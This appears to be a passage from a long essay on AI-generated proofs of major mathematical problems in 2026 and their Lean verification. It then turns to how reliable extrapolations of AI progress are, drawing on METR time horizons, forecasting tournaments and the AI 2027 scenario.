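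People can picture this outline without understanding the proof. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

The proof that people read in a paper may not be the one that the computer checked. As a simple example, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted its proof although the user's argument was wrong.

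Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof too. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs.

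They also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than deciding whether programs stop. This claim covers all possible texts, and experts can still compare a single paper with its code. Until they do, someone could fully understand OpenAI's paper without understanding the proof that Lean verified.

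### The flood of results in October

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Some manuscripts were wrong or needed changes, and Roberts reports later corrections and withdrawals in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

The most striking result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 proposal that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly one half. If he was right, the number of primes below any given value stays as close as possible to a simple estimate. OpenAI's model produced two proofs of a weaker "quasi-Riemann" statement, that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed boundary less than 1. One manuscript put the boundary at 7/8 and the other at 11/12. kwnorton reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that in late October the mathematician Alexander Dunn believed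 the 11/12 proof was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. It published proofs that settle the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced by the withheld proof before releasing it. Outsiders haven't seen that proof, so the fact that they don't understand it isn't evidence of a limit on human thought.

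### A correct proof that nobody can yet explain

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Code can run successfully in Lean but prove a different statement from the intended one, so the communities took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false result, provided that standard set theory is sound.

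People could use the result at once. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis was true, and these theorems no longer depend on that assumption. But James Maynard, who was 98% or 99% certain of the proof, told The New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* quotes Alpöge conceding that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that the Lean code was the only reason to take the claim seriously.

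Much of the proof's original length was unnecessary. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), within five days Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, rewrote it in about 76,000 lines. At 50 lines a page, this would cut the proof from 340,000 pages to about 1,500. Sernau also released a more readable version about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest proof isn't necessarily the easiest to understand.

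Rubinstein, a number theorist, has been writing a more conventional account with the help of three AI systems. His 265-page draft of November 22 reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements that it didn't prove. miho's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions longer expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages but no complete independent review by people.

A few weeks is not long to go without an explanation, even when the proof comes from a human working in an established field. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in fewer than 100 pages, and other mathematicians took about three years to publish full accounts of it.

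### What has failed so far

The table compares how far people have got with each proof.

| Result | Is it correct? | Have people followed the steps? | Do they know why it holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | yes, with a full computer check | the argument, but not every case | they know the strategy but no short reason |
| Kepler conjecture | yes, with a full computer check | the argument, but not every calculation | they know the strategy but no short reason |
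| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | the Lean theorem is | partly, and the paper differs from the code | they know the outline but had learned little by late September |
| Quasi-Riemann, 11/12 version | probably | experts were reviewing it in October | partly, since many of the ideas are familiar |
| Riemann hypothesis | yes, according to several checkers | not in full | not yet |

Computers have checked results well where a formal proof exists, and people can use those results without understanding them. Since 1976, there have been some proofs in which people cannot follow every step. Mathematicians now miss understanding the most, because the machine-written proofs explain neither the main ideas nor the routine cases.

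How much this matters depends on what people want from a proof. On his blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who takes the right volume from a library containing every possible book. "Now the work on RH [the Riemann hypothesis] can begin," he wrote. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering.

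### A missing concept or a long argument

None of these cases shows that there are concepts people could never form. Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many ideas that mathematicians had "toyed with" but never put together. He suggests that they may have lacked the courage, the foresight or the mental capacity to do so. Dunn's earlier techniques contributed to one of the manuscripts.

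The full Riemann proof looked completely different to Keating at first glance, so it is a better place to look for something new. But Alpöge says it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used decades ago on a related problem. Claude's most surprising suggestion was to use a long chain of theta lifts, a construction specialists already knew. For a sum of a million terms, the chain would have about a thousand links. No one seems to have thought of using so many, but a specialist can understand the suggestion.

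Terence Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Even if Claude's proof contains either, people may be able to learn it now that it exists, as they learned calculus. Mathematicians are still examining a draft proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, though they might still struggle with the ideas in Claude's proof.

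In its strongest sense, "unimaginable" describes a concept that human language can't express, and a Lean proof could never reveal one. Alpöge's code builds directly on Mathlib, so every new term in it is ultimately defined by terms people wrote. Someone could in principle replace each new term with its definition until only familiar ones remained. An AI might have used an inexpressible idea to find the proof, but that idea wouldn't appear in the code. Both Lean and the teachability filter in the chess study accept only what one system can pass to another in a particular form.

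A proof can be too long to understand even if every term in it is familiar. Some short statements have only extremely long proofs. If we could always calculate a maximum length for a statement's shortest proof, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement. So some theorems may have no proof short enough for a person to hold in mind. The four-colour theorem might be a mild example, since after fifty years every known proof still relies on a computer to check hundreds of cases.

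People could also fall behind even if no single idea is too difficult for them. If a team of experts needed a month to explain each of the 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October batch, it would take about sixty years to finish. More teams would help, and so might AI systems that write better explanations, as Rubinstein is trying to do with his draft. But if machines keep producing results faster than people can absorb them, most of those results could remain unfamiliar to everyone.

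## How far the extrapolations can be trusted

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came much sooner than most forecasters had expected. Forecasts of slow progress therefore have a poor recent record, but that doesn't make forecasts of fast progress reliable, because exponential growth magnifies small errors.

### How errors compound

METR's doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days differ mainly because their trend lines start in 2019, 2023 and 2024 respectively. If the best time horizon is now 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and grows exponentially for two more years, it would double 3.7, 5.6 or 8.2 times, depending on the rate. The table also shows the results of starting from either end of METR's 95% interval for the model.

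| Doubling time | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 110 hours | 210 hours | 720 hours |
| 131 days | 410 hours | 770 hours | 2,600 hours |
| 89 days | 2,600 hours | 4,800 hours | 17,000 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the middle column ranges from about five weeks of work to nearly two and a half years. The whole table ranges from under three weeks to more than eight years.

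An error in the starting value multiplies every later value by the same amount. Starting values of 8.5 and 55 hours are 2.7 doublings apart, so at 131 days per doubling, choosing one over the other shifts the forecast by just under a year, no matter how far ahead it extends. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows as the forecast gets longer. Forecasts based on the fastest and slowest rates differ 23-fold after two years and about 530-fold after four.

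The two errors also affect each other, because a mistaken reading at the end of the chart tilts the trend line. Lee pointed out in April that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was too wide to tell whether the latest speed-up was real or a statistical artefact.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level depend less on the assumed growth rate than forecasts of the level it will reach by a given date. From 16 hours, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 3.7 years at the slowest rate and 1.7 at the fastest. People whose forecasts of the horizon in two years differ 23-fold may therefore differ by only two years on when it will reach a particular length.

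A gradual change in the doubling time also affects the forecast. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last. After two years the horizon is about 3,400 hours. If each is 10% longer instead, the horizon is about 400 hours. In both cases the second doubling differs from the first by only 13 days, which is far too little to detect in METR's data.

In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete, its time horizon, would double every 170 days. He chose a figure between that year's doubling time of 135 days and the historical 210 days. At that rate, AI would complete two-week tasks with 50% success around the start of 2028. If second-hand reports that GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work are right, the horizon was about ten months ahead of that schedule by September 2026. He also calculated that AI would complete month-long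 tasks with 80% success in four years, but he wasn't very confident about extrapolating that far. By then growth in compute would probably be slowing, while more general abilities might make horizons grow faster than exponentially.

### How long an unexplained trend lasts

When nobody understands what causes a trend, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests expecting it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. It illustrates this with two geysers. One that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to.

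The rule assumes that we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the middle half. At the beginning of the middle half, a quarter of the trend's life is over and three quarters remain, so it will last three times its present age. At the end of the middle half, three quarters are over and one remains, so it will last a third of its present age. If T is the trend's age, the chance that it ends within a further time t is:

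t / (T + t)

For a trend that began seven years ago, in 2019, the 50% interval for how much longer it will last is two years and four months to 21 years, which puts its end between about the beginning of 2029 and 2047. The median end date is 2033. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

How far an extrapolation can be trusted depends on the trend. The faster growth that Epoch AI dates from April 2024 is only about two and a half years old. Under the rule, it has a 50% chance of lasting between ten months and seven and a half years more, and a 44% chance of ending within two years. The rule estimates only the time until the trend next changes, and that change could be a speed-up.

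The argument assumes that people look at a trend at a random moment, which may be wrong for AI. People start drawing charts once growth has become dramatic, and in an epidemic that may be shortly before the peak.

Knowledge of what drives a trend should override the rule. Epidemiologists can forecast an epidemic's peak from how fast the disease spreads, how soon patients recover and how many people can still catch it, without knowing how long cases have been rising. Similarly, the size of the world economy limits spending on AI hardware. That spending has grown about 2.5 times a year for roughly a decade, so the rule gives the trend an even chance of lasting another decade. But ten more years at that rate would multiply spending by about 9,500. A company that now spends $10 billion a year would then spend $95 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, so the trend will almost certainly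 end sooner.

Without such knowledge, people often expect a trend to flatten too early. The essay describes how the United Nations kept forecasting that declines in countries' birth rates were about to slow, while the rates kept falling. South Korea's rate may have levelled off last year, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling. Official forecasters made the same mistake with solar power, predicting year after year that its growth was about to level off. The essay highlights the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's horizons, a curve that the next leading model exceeded.

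These examples don't show how often such predictions fail, because they were chosen for the essay because they had failed. But airspeed did stop rising. The record for aircraft with air-breathing engines had been climbing for about 70 years when it reached its present level in 1976. The rule would then have given less than a 3% chance that the climb would end within two years, but it had already ended. An engineer who knew the limits of the engines and an economist who knew what governments would pay for could have made a better prediction.

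### What forecasters got right and wrong

The best organised test of AI forecasts was a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions, mostly about politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Four of these concerned AI's results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The figures for gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 were 8.6% and 2.3%.

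The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply biased against technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group did better than a program that extended the current trend. This isn't strong evidence for extrapolation, because individuals also failed to beat a program that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and both programs do well on those.

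The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about AI. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. One reader noted that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

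The panel's forecasts were slow again in spring 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert also gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, it would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours by early 2027.

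The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI apparently solved two in autumn 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of that kind was about 2054.

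Todd (2026) cites that survey in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores forecasters over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

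His own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. One reason was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

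Forecasts for a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%, but the forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. In another comparison, survey respondents overestimated progress on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%.

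That comparison comes from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario. Measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation and AI's contribution to research were behind. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the overall figure to 75%, but seven of those predictions were about computing power. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario would move from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

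Todd cites a later update that revised the grade to 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At the start of the year, the group had marked AI's contribution to research as behind the scenario, but in November it concluded that the contribution was five months ahead. On real work, though, the scenario looks far too fast. Naam calculates that it implies 80% horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 114 times as long as Google's.

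### What people expect now

The institute's panel still expects AGI much later than AI companies do. Under its demanding definition, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, though many people quote that date without the condition.

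Anthropic's forecast will soon be tested. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt this. Progress in mathematics has fit the forecast well, but in METR's November tests models were still poor at work that needs judgement. If Todd's correction for company leaders applies to longer forecasts, "late 2026" could mean any time up to about 2030.

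### What a good short-run record shows

People who expected AI to slow down soon have mostly been wrong, so anyone who still expects it should explain what has changed. But the missed forecasts aren't independent pieces of evidence. If progress sped up once, around 2024, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue would all turn out too low. Someone who always predicts fast progress would have a good record over those 18 months without special insight.

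In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about the long-term risks facing humanity. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks, so relying only on their forecasts doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Forecasting skill is also measured mostly over short periods. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days is a small part of the time to 2050. AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters, and in September 2026 one won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, whose questions also had to be settled within months.

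Some forecasters have done well over longer periods. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a description of the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. That judgement comes from one of his co-authors, and one success among many forecasters could be luck. Still, his success shows that five-year forecasts of AI aren't hopeless. The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

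### Grading the claims

Claims about the future of AI differ in how much evidence they have and how far ahead it reaches.

| Claim | What people have measured | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs will keep growing exponentially | hardware for six decades, spending and algorithms for about one | strong for two or three years, weak after about 2030 |
| Scores on tests like today's will keep rising as fast | about seven years of time horizons, and several broad indexes | fairly strong for a year or two |
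| Performance in real work will rise as fast as test scores | several months of records from AI companies | moderate that it is rising, weak on how fast |
| AI research will keep accelerating by itself | about a year at one company, with much of the evidence redacted | weak |
| More ability will bring a new kind of cognition | no quantity that anyone can plot | none from trends |

Extrapolations of input growth have the best support because people understand much of what drives it. Companies plan data centres years in advance, and anyone can work out what continued growth would cost. Extrapolations of test scores have a good record too, but nobody can explain the scores' rate of increase as well. They also apply only to tests like today's, which consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers.

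For real work, it is hard to predict even whether a forecast will be too high or too low. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Most of them also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right, even though AI spread through workplaces faster than they expected.

Self-sustaining acceleration gets a weak grade, although recent evidence has moved in its favour. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, and METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration either. They later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but even that implies a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. Forecasting an explosion therefore requires extrapolating the loop's strength from about a year of data.

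The claim about a new kind of cognition rests on one historical case, the change from ape to human minds, so it isn't a trend extrapolation. An extrapolation needs repeated measurements of one quantity and a reason to think that the quantity will reach some level. A single case can't show how far apart the thresholds between kinds of cognition are, or whether there is another one. The rule about unexplained trends doesn't apply either, because it estimates how long an existing trend will continue, not whether something new will begin.

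METR's chart can't be used to estimate how likely a new kind of thinking is, because every time horizon on it describes work that people can do. That estimate has to come from arguments about minds. If there is another threshold, a shorter doubling time would mean that machines reach it sooner, but it is hardly evidence that the threshold exists.
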